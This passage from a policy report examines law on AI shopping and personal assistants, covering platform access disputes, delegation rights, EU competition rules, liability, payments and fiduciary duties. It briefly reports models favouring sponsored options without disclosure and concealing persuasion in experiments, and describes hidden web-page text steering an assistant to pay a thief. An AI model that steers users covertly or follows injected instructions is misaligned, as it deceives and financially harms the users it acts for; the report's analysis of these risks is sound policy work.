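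On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The hacking laws apply to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that the user was accessing Amazon, with Comet as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the laws could make ordinary customers criminals for using an assistant. They wrote that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider.

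McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. They had in mind users who reach Amazon through their own computers. Muse works from a computer in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta, rather than the user, is accessing Amazon. The judges also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

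On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaching conditions they had agreed to. The next day, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court. That filing is the last reported step in the case. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping assistants, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

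The move to contract law may be worse for users. A shop's terms bind the customer as well as any company, and the shop can enforce them by closing the customer's account. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable.

### Reasons to refuse access

Amazon's objections are about transparency and security as well as money. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes account data. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because secure storage supplies them without exposing them to the model. In the Perplexity case, Amazon pointed to documented security flaws in Comet, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

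These are reasonable concerns. A shop that can't tell an assistant from a thief with a stolen password has to treat both with suspicion, and it may have to refund the customer when something goes wrong. Automated visits can overload a site and confuse systems that detect fraud by watching how people behave. Messaging services have a stronger case for refusing access, because a user's account also contains other people's messages. Muse's reading of Signal messages from notifications is an example of what these services fear.

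Amazon's public position suggests that it might refuse even an assistant that identified itself, stored no passwords and passed an independent security check. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside assistants should respect a company's decision "about whether or not to participate", which amounts to a right to refuse for any reason. Scot Wingo, an analyst quoted in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), offers a commercial explanation, which is that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" rather than its back end.

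In January 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon itself had listed their products through Buy for Me without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out by email. That fits the principle that a shop may refuse, but the shop has to find out about the listing and object, while Amazon expects Meta to stay away once asked.

### A right to choose who operates the account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask a narrower question than whether platforms must open up. If a customer may search, compare and buy by hand, may she choose software to do the same things for her? They propose a "delegation right" with four limits:

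- the user can withdraw it at any time;
- the account stays hers, and the assistant acts only as her representative;
- the assistant can't do anything that she couldn't do herself;
- the right covers only how she uses the account, so it gives no general licence to copy data or get around security.

Their economic model has three parties: the user, the assistant's provider and the platform. Each invests in making the arrangement work before they settle how to divide the gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider could spend $3 million adapting its assistant to one shop's website, and the work would be worth $5 million to the provider and its users, a net gain of $2 million. Because the shop controls access to its website, it can threaten to block the assistant once the provider has spent the money, unless it gets half of the $5 million. The provider and its users would be left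 with $2.5 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so a provider that expects this won't do the work.

Giving users full control removes the threat, but the provider may then leave out safeguards that mostly protect others. Suppose the assistant's carelessness would cause $1 million in fraud losses, and safeguards costing $400,000 would prevent them. If the shop and other customers bear three-quarters of the losses, the safeguards save the provider only $250,000, so it leaves them out.

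Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, certified delegation. A platform couldn't refuse an assistant merely for being automated if the assistant met standards on user authorisation, record-keeping, security, data minimisation and the number of requests it sends, but it could still block any assistant that failed them. Their simulations support this approach, but they chose the parameter values themselves and don't present the results as estimates of any real dispute.

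They don't expect one rule to suit every service. They think the case for access is strong for shopping assistants, which mostly save their users time, but that other people's privacy matters more in the dispute between WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and Doubao, an assistant built into some Chinese phones.

The proposal seems the most sensible of those available, but much depends on who writes the standards. Platforms could use the standards to shut out competitors, while assistant companies would want weak ones. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft in the US Senate, also contains an access right.

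### What European competition law can do

European regulators have already acted on access to messaging and phones. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business tools to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026, while its own Meta AI remained in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained a system designed for businesses to talk to customers. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that month. After the Commission signalled in February 2026 that it would also intervene, Meta offered to admit rivals in Europe for a year in return for a fee, which could still shut them out if it were high enough.

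That investigation used ordinary competition law, which requires a regulator to show that a dominant company has abused its position. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, sets rules in advance for the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion or has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion, and if one of its core services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, qualify. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

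**Portability.** The EU's Digital Markets Act gives users of a gatekeeper's core services the right to free, continuous access to the data they provide or generate, and to have it sent to another company. For an assistant, the useful data to export would be its memory, including the user's preferences, corrections and standing rules. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a workaround in which users paste in a prompt asking their old assistant to list what it has stored about them, then give the answer to Claude. This is quick, but the old assistant may leave things out. A complete export would be more reliable but also more dangerous, because one file could hold details of a family's illnesses and debts, and a fraudulent assistant could ask for it.

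**Interoperability** means that different companies' products can work together. Gatekeepers must give other companies the same access to phone operating system features that their own services have, subject to strictly necessary security measures. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requires of Google, so that rival assistants could use the Android features that Gemini uses. This kind of rule matters most for the cycle, because an assistant that can't read the calendar or open other apps can't become useful. Such rules can also delay products. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones for months, blaming the DMA's interoperability rules.

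**Choice screens** ask people to pick a browser, search engine or virtual assistant from a list instead of accepting the default, but they may change less than regulators hope. In an experiment with American computer users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that making people choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. People seem to need to try an alternative before they switch, and an assistant takes longer to try out than a search engine, so choice screens would probably work better if people could move their old assistant's memory to the new one.

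**Bans on self-preferencing** stop a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above competitors' similar ones. The DMA's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees only one result, so it fits assistants that give a single answer. These bans are hard to enforce, however. Zac and Gal point out that favouritism is harder to detect in advice than in a visible ranking. They found that a neutral language model could spot manipulative wording with moderate accuracy, which might help regulators choose which conversations to read.

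The DMA still has gaps. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but its duties apply only to services the Commission has designated. Its interoperability rule covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not shops. As Zhang and Xu observe, a platform can let users export all their data and still forbid an assistant to operate their accounts. The DMA does not clearly require Amazon to admit Muse or Comet.

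### How concentrated the market is

The available figures mostly cover chatbots, not assistants that carry out tasks. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI chatbot sites at about 87% in January 2025 and about 65% a year later. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to more than 21%.

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. American guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The score for chatbot sites fell from about 7,600 to about 4,700 in a year. That is still far above the threshold, but the leader would not have lost so much market share so quickly if its users had been firmly locked in.

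Google, which already owned the leading search engine, browser and phone operating system, gained the most. This fits the prediction by Kapoor and colleagues that existing platforms would have an advantage, although Google's models also improved a lot that year. Counting brands can also understate concentration, because different brands may use the same company's models. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would use Google's models, which would mean that the built-in assistants on both iPhones and Android phones rely on Google's technology.

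Website visits leave out phone apps and assistants inside other products, and many people use more than one chatbot. People can easily ask two chatbots the same question, but few would let two assistants manage the same inbox, so users may be less likely to switch away from assistants that act for them than these figures suggest. Without a public user count for Dots, nobody can work out market shares for assistants of that kind. The most useful figure would be how many long-standing users leave when an assistant raises its price or starts to carry adverts, but no provider seems to publish it.

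## What existing law covers and where it falls short

Suppose an assistant agrees to sell its user's car for half what it is worth. The buyer wants the car, the user wants to keep it, and the provider cites its terms of service. Few statutes mention AI assistants, so a court would have to settle the dispute with rules written for people, companies and simple machines. Courts can usually identify someone responsible under those rules, but the person harmed is much less certain to be compensated.

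### Whose act it is

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to change someone else's legal position, for instance by signing a contract for them. If an agent exceeds that authority, the other party can sue it. An AI assistant acts as its user's agent in the everyday sense, but it can't be one in law because software has no legal personality, so it can't own property, owe a debt or be a defendant. *AI and agency law*, a guide by the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that software becomes an agent simply by carrying out tasks.

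Courts tend to treat software as a tool and its output as the act of whoever uses it. An English court reasoned this way in 1971 about a car park's ticket machine, treating the machine's offer to each driver as the owner's. Nearly all American states have adopted a uniform statute under which two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it.

Whether a contract is binding depends mainly on what the other side could reasonably understand. If a buyer had accepted Muse's offer to take $100 less than Matt Robb's minimum, the deal would probably have bound Robb, because the buyer couldn't have known about his private minimum. Robb would have had a better defence if the price had been so low that the buyer must have realised it was a mistake.

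That defence is harder to apply when software acts for both sides. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, the customer sued, and Singapore's highest court ruled for the customer in 2020. Since the programs couldn't know anything, the majority asked what the programmer had known, and found that he hadn't written the program to exploit such an error. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it works poorly for a language model, which composes its terms when the deal is made, long after its developers have finished their work.

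A user who has to honour a bad deal may still be able to recover the loss from one of the parties listed in the table.

| Party | When it may be responsible | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User | To outsiders who relied on what the assistant said or agreed | The user may not know what that was |
| Deployer | To its users, under contract and consumer law | Terms of service limit liability, and the user has to prove a fault |
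| Developer | To anyone harmed by a careless or defective design | It often has no contract with the user |
| Other party | If it exploited an obvious mistake or planted instructions | It may be anonymous or abroad |

Often several companies contributed to the harm. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises how British regulators divide responsibility for preventing it. The company that provides the model should monitor it and have emergency controls, the company that builds a system on it should adapt those controls, and the deployer should supervise the system in use. This division is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much each company owes when all three made small mistakes.

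Uncertainty about liability can prevent companies from getting suitable insurance, according to the Law Commission (2025), which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. If harm then occurs, victims may get no help or may need public money. The Commission may later run a project on civil or criminal liability for what AI does, but hasn't committed to one.

Another approach is to limit what people can delegate. In a working paper, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a "traffic light" system that would require more authorisation for riskier tasks, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI system. Buying groceries would presumably get a green light, and making a will might go on the list.

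### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

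Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

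The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the correct policy was in writing. Someone whose assistant compared forty flights and picked an overpriced one would probably have no record of the comparison and no written standard to judge the choice against.

The case also involved a company's assistant talking to a customer. With a user's own assistant, the same reasoning makes the user responsible. Suppose a woman's assistant falsely tells a buyer that her car has never been in an accident. In England, the buyer could claim damages from her for misrepresentation unless she proved that she had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That would be hard to prove if she didn't know her assistant had made it. Treating the assistant as a tool protects the public from companies fairly well, but it can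 leave an ordinary user liable for software that she didn't design and can't inspect.

### Four scenarios in England and Wales

On 1 December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute published an analysis by the law firm AWO of how the law of England and Wales would handle four hypothetical but realistic cases. The analysis found "no meaningful protection" against the harms of AI assistants, as quoted in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). In Tech Policy Press, Julia Smakman, a researcher at the Institute, described the cases and explained why the law fell short.

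In the first, a wellbeing assistant seems attuned to its user's emotions but doesn't notice that her mental health is getting worse, and never directs her to professional help. She comes to depend on it and withdraws from other people. Medical device rules would require evidence that the product was safe, but they cover only products intended for a medical purpose. An app that its maker markets as "emotional support" will probably fall outside them, even if its users are ill. The woman could sue for negligence, but English courts generally award damages for psychological harm only when it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, so she would get nothing for loneliness or dependence alone. She would also have to show that a timely referral would have helped.

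In the second scenario, a personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments against his financial interests. An authorised financial firm running the assistant must follow the Consumer Duty, a British rule that requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant may fall outside financial regulation. General consumer law requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill, but a loss doesn't prove carelessness, because sensible investments can also lose money.

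The third concerns a legal advice assistant linked to a legal centre. It helps people on legal aid to answer letters about housing and benefits, but gets the law wrong, and a user loses income. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, including a software company, because only certain legal work, such as conducting a court case, is reserved for authorised lawyers. This user probably has the best claim of the four, because the centre's lawyers have their own professional duties. If the centre isn't responsible for the assistant's drafts, he would have to bring a claim against the developer and show that it had been careless.

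The last is the AI companion whose user drifts towards intolerant political views. Data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so the provider needs a special justification, such as explicit consent, to process them. But that law offers no remedy for a changed opinion. Human rights law protects freedom of thought, but people can use the Human Rights Act only against public authorities and others performing public functions. Election law mostly regulates campaigners and their spending. The user is also unlikely to complain, since by then he believes what the companion told him.

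### Why the claims fail

Many of these protections are all-or-nothing. A product either counts as a medical device or doesn't, and a firm either needs financial authorisation or doesn't. Companies can often avoid regulation by how they describe a product, for example as "emotional support". Thresholds are useful because without them a diary app might need the same testing as a heart monitor. But they suit general-purpose assistants badly, because people can use the same product as both a diary and a therapist.

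Getting evidence is also difficult. The UK version of Europe's data protection law entitles people to general information about how a company uses their data, but Smakman points out that this doesn't extend to how an assistant operated in a particular case. A user may therefore know that she lost money but be unable to find out which options the assistant rejected, or why.

Even with full records, she would often have to prove that the developer fell below the required standard of care, and nobody has defined that standard for AI assistants. Courts usually ask what a reasonable company in the same business would have done. Every developer's models sometimes make things up, so a developer could argue that a false answer doesn't prove it was careless. A user could reply that a reasonable company wouldn't offer such a product to people who may lose their homes if the answer is wrong. Both arguments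 are plausible, and courts will need actual cases to decide between them.

Existing law does not cover some harms at all, including emotional dependence and gradual changes of opinion. There is good reason to be cautious about extending it to them, because newspapers, friends and priests also change people's minds, and few people would want courts to award damages for that. The law may also disadvantage people who trust their assistant. Smakman notes that it can require victims to have taken opportunities to limit their losses, which people who rely heavily on an assistant are less likely to do.

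Private claims work worst for small losses. If an assistant steers 500,000 people towards products that cost each of them £40 too much, they lose £20 million in total, but none of them will pay a technical expert thousands of pounds to recover £40.

The Institute chose its scenarios to test the law, so four failures don't mean that the law fails in most disputes. Many will resemble Moffatt's, with a clear promise and a small sum at stake. There also seems to be no English judgment on a consumer AI assistant yet, and judges may be more willing to adapt old rules than AWO suggests.

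### The British regulators' position

Four British regulators coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that doesn't state official policy, all four agree that existing rules cover AI agents and that an assistant's autonomy doesn't reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it.

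The paper imagines a large retailer whose assistant recommends products, answers complaints and arranges refunds. The ICO might get involved if the assistant decides by itself who gets credit, and the FCA if it recommends insurance. If it searches other shops' websites, it could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom would then expect the retailer to assess the risk of showing people illegal content, such as fraud. The CMA would deal with wrongly refused refunds, unfair terms and hidden steering of customers.

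The CMA has given the most practical advice. In the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published three months after the Institute's analysis, it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. They should:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
- test the system before using it, and have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly;
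- correct problems quickly, especially when the system reaches many people or vulnerable ones.

One of its examples is an assistant that searches for the cheapest deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the assistant searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. This would apply to much of the sponsored steering in the flight-booking experiments.

The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken that law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and make it compensate customers. In August, after a meeting in Parliament, the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) repeated the general position. An FCA director told the meeting that the FCA relies on frameworks such as the Consumer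 Duty instead of writing AI-specific rules.

The regulators and the Institute disagree less than they seem to, because the regulators are describing what organisations must do, while the Institute asked whether an injured person would be compensated. A company can break a clear duty and never pay because the victim can't prove what happened. Enforcement by a regulator solves part of this problem. The CMA can demand documents that a customer would never see, and can treat half a million losses of £40 as one case.

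But regulators can enforce only the rules they have. The CMA's guidance would not make the wellbeing app a medical device or give the political companion's user a legal claim. The DRCF concedes that responsibility may become harder to establish when several assistants deal with one another, and businesses that answered its consultation asked for clarification on this. The regulators' position will be more convincing once one of them penalises a company for what its assistant did to a consumer, which doesn't seem to have happened yet.

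### Consent and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, applies to most organisations that handle personal data. It exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. This usually exempts a man who connects his inbox to an assistant, even though the inbox contains his friends' messages, but it doesn't exempt the assistant's provider.

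When a provider relies on consent, that consent must be informed, freely given, specific to a purpose, and as easy to withdraw as to give. This works for signing up to a newsletter, but an assistant might gather data from several sources, compare products, accept a shop's terms, pay and pass on the user's address within seconds. The DRCF warns that the user may not experience these as separate decisions. Asking for consent to each would cause the same fatigue as constant approval prompts.

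Providers can also rely on other legal grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. For the friends' messages, the most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to weigh its own or its user's interests against the friends' interests. The friends usually won't know about this weighing, so they are unlikely to challenge the result.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. With some exceptions, people can ask for a human to review such a decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised this rule, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes, and broadly allows more automated decisions as long as people can contest them. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on automated decisions.

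These rules were designed for organisations that make decisions about people, but assistants do more than that. If a bank's system rejects a mortgage application, the applicant can demand a human review. If her own assistant picks an unsuitable mortgage for her, the consequences may be just as serious, but she chose to delegate the decision, and explicit consent is one of the GDPR's exceptions. She would probably do better under contract or consumer law.

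### Payments and financial advice

A customer's protection under payment law depends heavily on whether she authorised the payment. British banks normally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If an assistant buys the wrong headphones using permission she gave it, the payment is probably authorised, so this protection doesn't apply. She can still cancel most online purchases within 14 days if she changes her mind. That right covers the headphones, but not shares or concert tickets for a fixed date.

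Prompt injection makes the issue harder. Suppose text hidden on a web page causes an assistant to send £500 to a thief. The user authorised the assistant to make payments, but she never agreed to this one. Her bank might argue that the instruction came through a channel she had set up, or that she was grossly negligent to give software her password. Under American rules on electronic transfers, if a customer gives another person her card or code, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Legislators had relatives and employees in mind, and it isn't clear whether this exception covers software.

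*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in consumer finance commissioned by the FCA's board, concludes that the payment rules assume a human approves the payment. They aren't suited to customers who set limits in advance and let an assistant pay days later. A bank that doesn't know who will bear a loss will probably ask the customer to confirm every step, which is safe but removes most of the benefit of delegation.

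In Britain, a company needs FCA authorisation to give personal recommendations about certain financial products as a business, but not to give general information. A general-purpose assistant that reads someone's pension statements and suggests a fund may be doing much the same thing as an adviser, while its provider maintains that it offers only information. Authorised firms complained to Mills that they can't offer such personalised help without meeting obligations that AI companies don't have.

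Only about 9% of British consumers receive regulated financial advice, while about 26% trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Many don't realise that they may have no formal route to compensation. Bringing these assistants fully under the advice rules could protect them, but it could also lead providers to refuse financial questions, which would leave many people with no help.

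Mills considers the overall framework sound and recommends that the FCA examine the role of general-purpose models within three to six months of the July report, by January 2027 at the latest. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman also expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice. But Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* cites a warning from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient.

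### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has different rules for different risks. They take effect in stages.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Any AI system |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, assessment of serious risks |
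| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Assistants that talk to people, unless it is obvious |
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses | Originally 2 August 2026; amendments proposed in November 2025 move this to December 2027 | Uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |

The ban on manipulation covers a dishonest assistant only under strict conditions. The system has to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

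The bookshop experiment shows how much the ban leaves out. The models that concealed their persuasion might well meet the conditions on deception and changed choices, but buying a slightly less suitable novel isn't a significant harm. A model that promotes payday loans to someone who has just gambled away their savings comes much closer to meeting the ban's conditions, because it exploits the person's economic situation and could cost them a lot of money.

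The AI Act's high-risk category depends on what a system is for. It includes software meant to assess people's creditworthiness and software meant to influence how they vote. A companion app that starts discussing politics isn't meant to influence votes, so it probably falls outside the category. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticise laws built on fixed categories more broadly, including American state laws on automated decisions. An assistant can cause harm that fits none of the categories and that the user can't see, for example by favouring products that earn its provider a commission. But the AI Act was meant to work alongside other EU law, which bans unfair commercial practices, including hidden advertising.

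The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is less famous but may do more for people seeking compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These powers address two of the obstacles in the English scenarios. But the directive covers only injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, so it doesn't help someone who only lost money on a bad purchase or whose opinions changed.

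### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI assistants, and state laws mostly target narrow uses. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. Much of the oversight therefore depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

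A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them.

Suppose an assistant recommends a $1,000 partner flight and doesn't mention an equivalent one for $600. If the provider advertised "the best fares for you", the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. Without such a promise, the FTC could argue unfairness, because the user loses $400 and can't avoid a loss she can't see. The provider might reply that commissions pay for a free service and that anyone can check another site. The FTC's argument seems stronger, at least when the assistant's selling point is that users needn't check, but no court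 has ruled on the question.

In 2024, the FTC brought AI cases against DoNotPay, for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do, and against two other companies that falsely promised customers they would make money. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that these cases concerned misleading marketing and did not address the conflict of interest between an assistant's provider and its users. They see a better precedent in the FTC's recent unfairness cases against manipulative website design and excessive data collection. The FTC also expects companies to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement. In principle this applies to an assistant's recommendations, though it's unclear how the agency would enforce it.

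The FTC's enforcement powers are also limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers directly through the courts. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

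## A legal duty to put the user first

Consumer law mostly prohibits companies from deceiving their customers or treating them unfairly. Trustees, lawyers and doctors must meet a stricter standard. They are fiduciaries, people who exercise judgement over someone else's important interests and must put those interests ahead of their own. Several legal scholars and researchers want companies that run AI assistants to meet the same standard.

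### What a fiduciary owes

A car dealer may recommend whichever car earns him the most, as long as he doesn't lie about it, but a trustee may not choose investments that way. In 1928 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the law holds a trustee to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* applies that line to technology companies. The details vary by profession, but a fiduciary, such as a trustee, generally owes loyalty (not acting on a conflict of interest), care (competent, informed judgement), confidentiality, and honesty about anything the other person needs to know.

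A fiduciary can break the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement that her own profit may have swayed. The beneficiaries therefore don't have to prove that she would otherwise have chosen a better investment.

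Users would have great trouble proving that an assistant had failed to put them first. A user sees the hotel that the assistant booked, but not the forty it passed over or why it rejected them. Experiments have shown that models will favour a sponsored option when a company asks them to, often without mentioning the sponsorship. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure can solve this, since it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and a better alternative to switch to.

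### The Stanford proposal and one hotel booking

In August 2026, Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and Jennifer King of Stanford University proposed a duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of AI assistants. These companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The duty would fall on the companies because software can't owe one. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article that reaches the same conclusion based on British, Australian and American law.

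Suppose a woman is travelling to Boston for an appointment at a cancer hospital. She asks her assistant to book three nights nearby for at most $250 a night. Of the two suitable hotels, one costs $180 a night and has better reviews, while the other costs $230 and pays the assistant's provider a 10% commission. If the assistant books the more expensive hotel, she pays $150 more for the three nights and the provider earns $69. Four obligations in the Stanford proposal would apply to this booking.

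The provider would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the assistant, such as a referral fee. The woman would learn about the commission, but not necessarily about the $180 hotel. Labels had little effect in the bookshop experiment, and this notice might not have much effect either.

The ban on steering would help her more. Companies would have to make sure their assistants don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" the users' interests. Steering a user to a hotel that costs an extra $150 and has worse reviews would surely count, but an extra $4 a night might not. A provider could earn a lot from millions of bookings that each stay just below whatever threshold the courts set.

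The booking gives the provider a record of which hospital she is visiting and how much she will pay. Under the duty, the provider could use this data only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to something else. It could pass her name and dates to the hotel, but without her consent it couldn't use the hospital's name to target adverts, train a model on the conversation, or tell local hotels what patients are willing to spend. Misusing the data would be a breach even if it did her no harm.

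The provider would also need her explicit consent before taking certain high-stakes actions or acting in fields the law lists as sensitive, such as financial services. It probably wouldn't need that consent to book a refundable hotel room, but it would to take out a loan for the trip.

The duty applies only when an assistant acts with delegated authority. If the woman had asked which hotel was best and then booked it herself, the provider could argue that it owed her no loyalty, even though the slanted advice would have cost her the same $150. The proposal therefore covers an assistant's actions much better than its influence, and few users would notice where the protection stops. *AI agent agency* warns that comparing assistants to legal agents leads consumers to assume that their assistant owes them loyalty, and so to rely on it too much.

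Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders. Their model is the 1974 American law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An ordinary hotel booking would presumably fall outside this first stage, even though they use an overpriced partner hotel as an example.

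Finance is still a sensible place to start, because losses can be large and regulators have long policed conflicted advice. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes two MIT researchers' agenda for turning fiduciary standards into something AI financial advisers can follow, partly through software modules that check compliance.

### Whether courts could start now

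Genasci Smith and colleagues think the duty needs new legislation or regulation. Under agency law, people must be able to control what their agents do, but users have little direct control over the companies behind their assistants. Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can begin without a statute because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of a case.

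Marks would have a court examine how the company markets its assistant, how the system is designed, how it presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. The assistant's own words could create the duty, for instance if it told a user it was there to look after her savings. The deployer would then owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the assistant had taken on, though it wouldn't become her doctor or lawyer. This approach covers advice as well as action, so the woman in Boston might have a claim even if she had booked the hotel herself.

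An earlier version of the idea never became established in law. In the 2010s Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" with special duties to the people whose data they collect (Balkin, 2015). LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet identified such a fiduciary, and described the idea as useful mainly as a model for legislation. Marks argues that the idea failed because nobody delegates a defined task to a platform like a social network. People do delegate tasks to AI assistants, which companies market as advisers, therapists and companions.

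Lange asks whether a company has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and whether the user reasonably relies on that. A general-purpose assistant would usually meet this test once someone had used it for months and entrusted it with personal details. Companies may well resist this reading. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading models and found none that expressly accepted duties of loyalty. But Marks argues that a company shouldn't be able to cultivate a user's trust and then disclaim responsibility in its standard terms.

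The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the point about control concerns agency law, whereas Marks relies on the wider law of fiduciaries and claims only that courts can make a start. A court might well accept Marks's argument against a therapy app that exploited a patient's dependence. It is much less likely to hear a case about a $150 hotel bill, because nobody would sue over that amount. A duty that covers everyday errands therefore probably needs a statute and a regulator to enforce it. The draft AI AGENT Act contains a loyalty clause.

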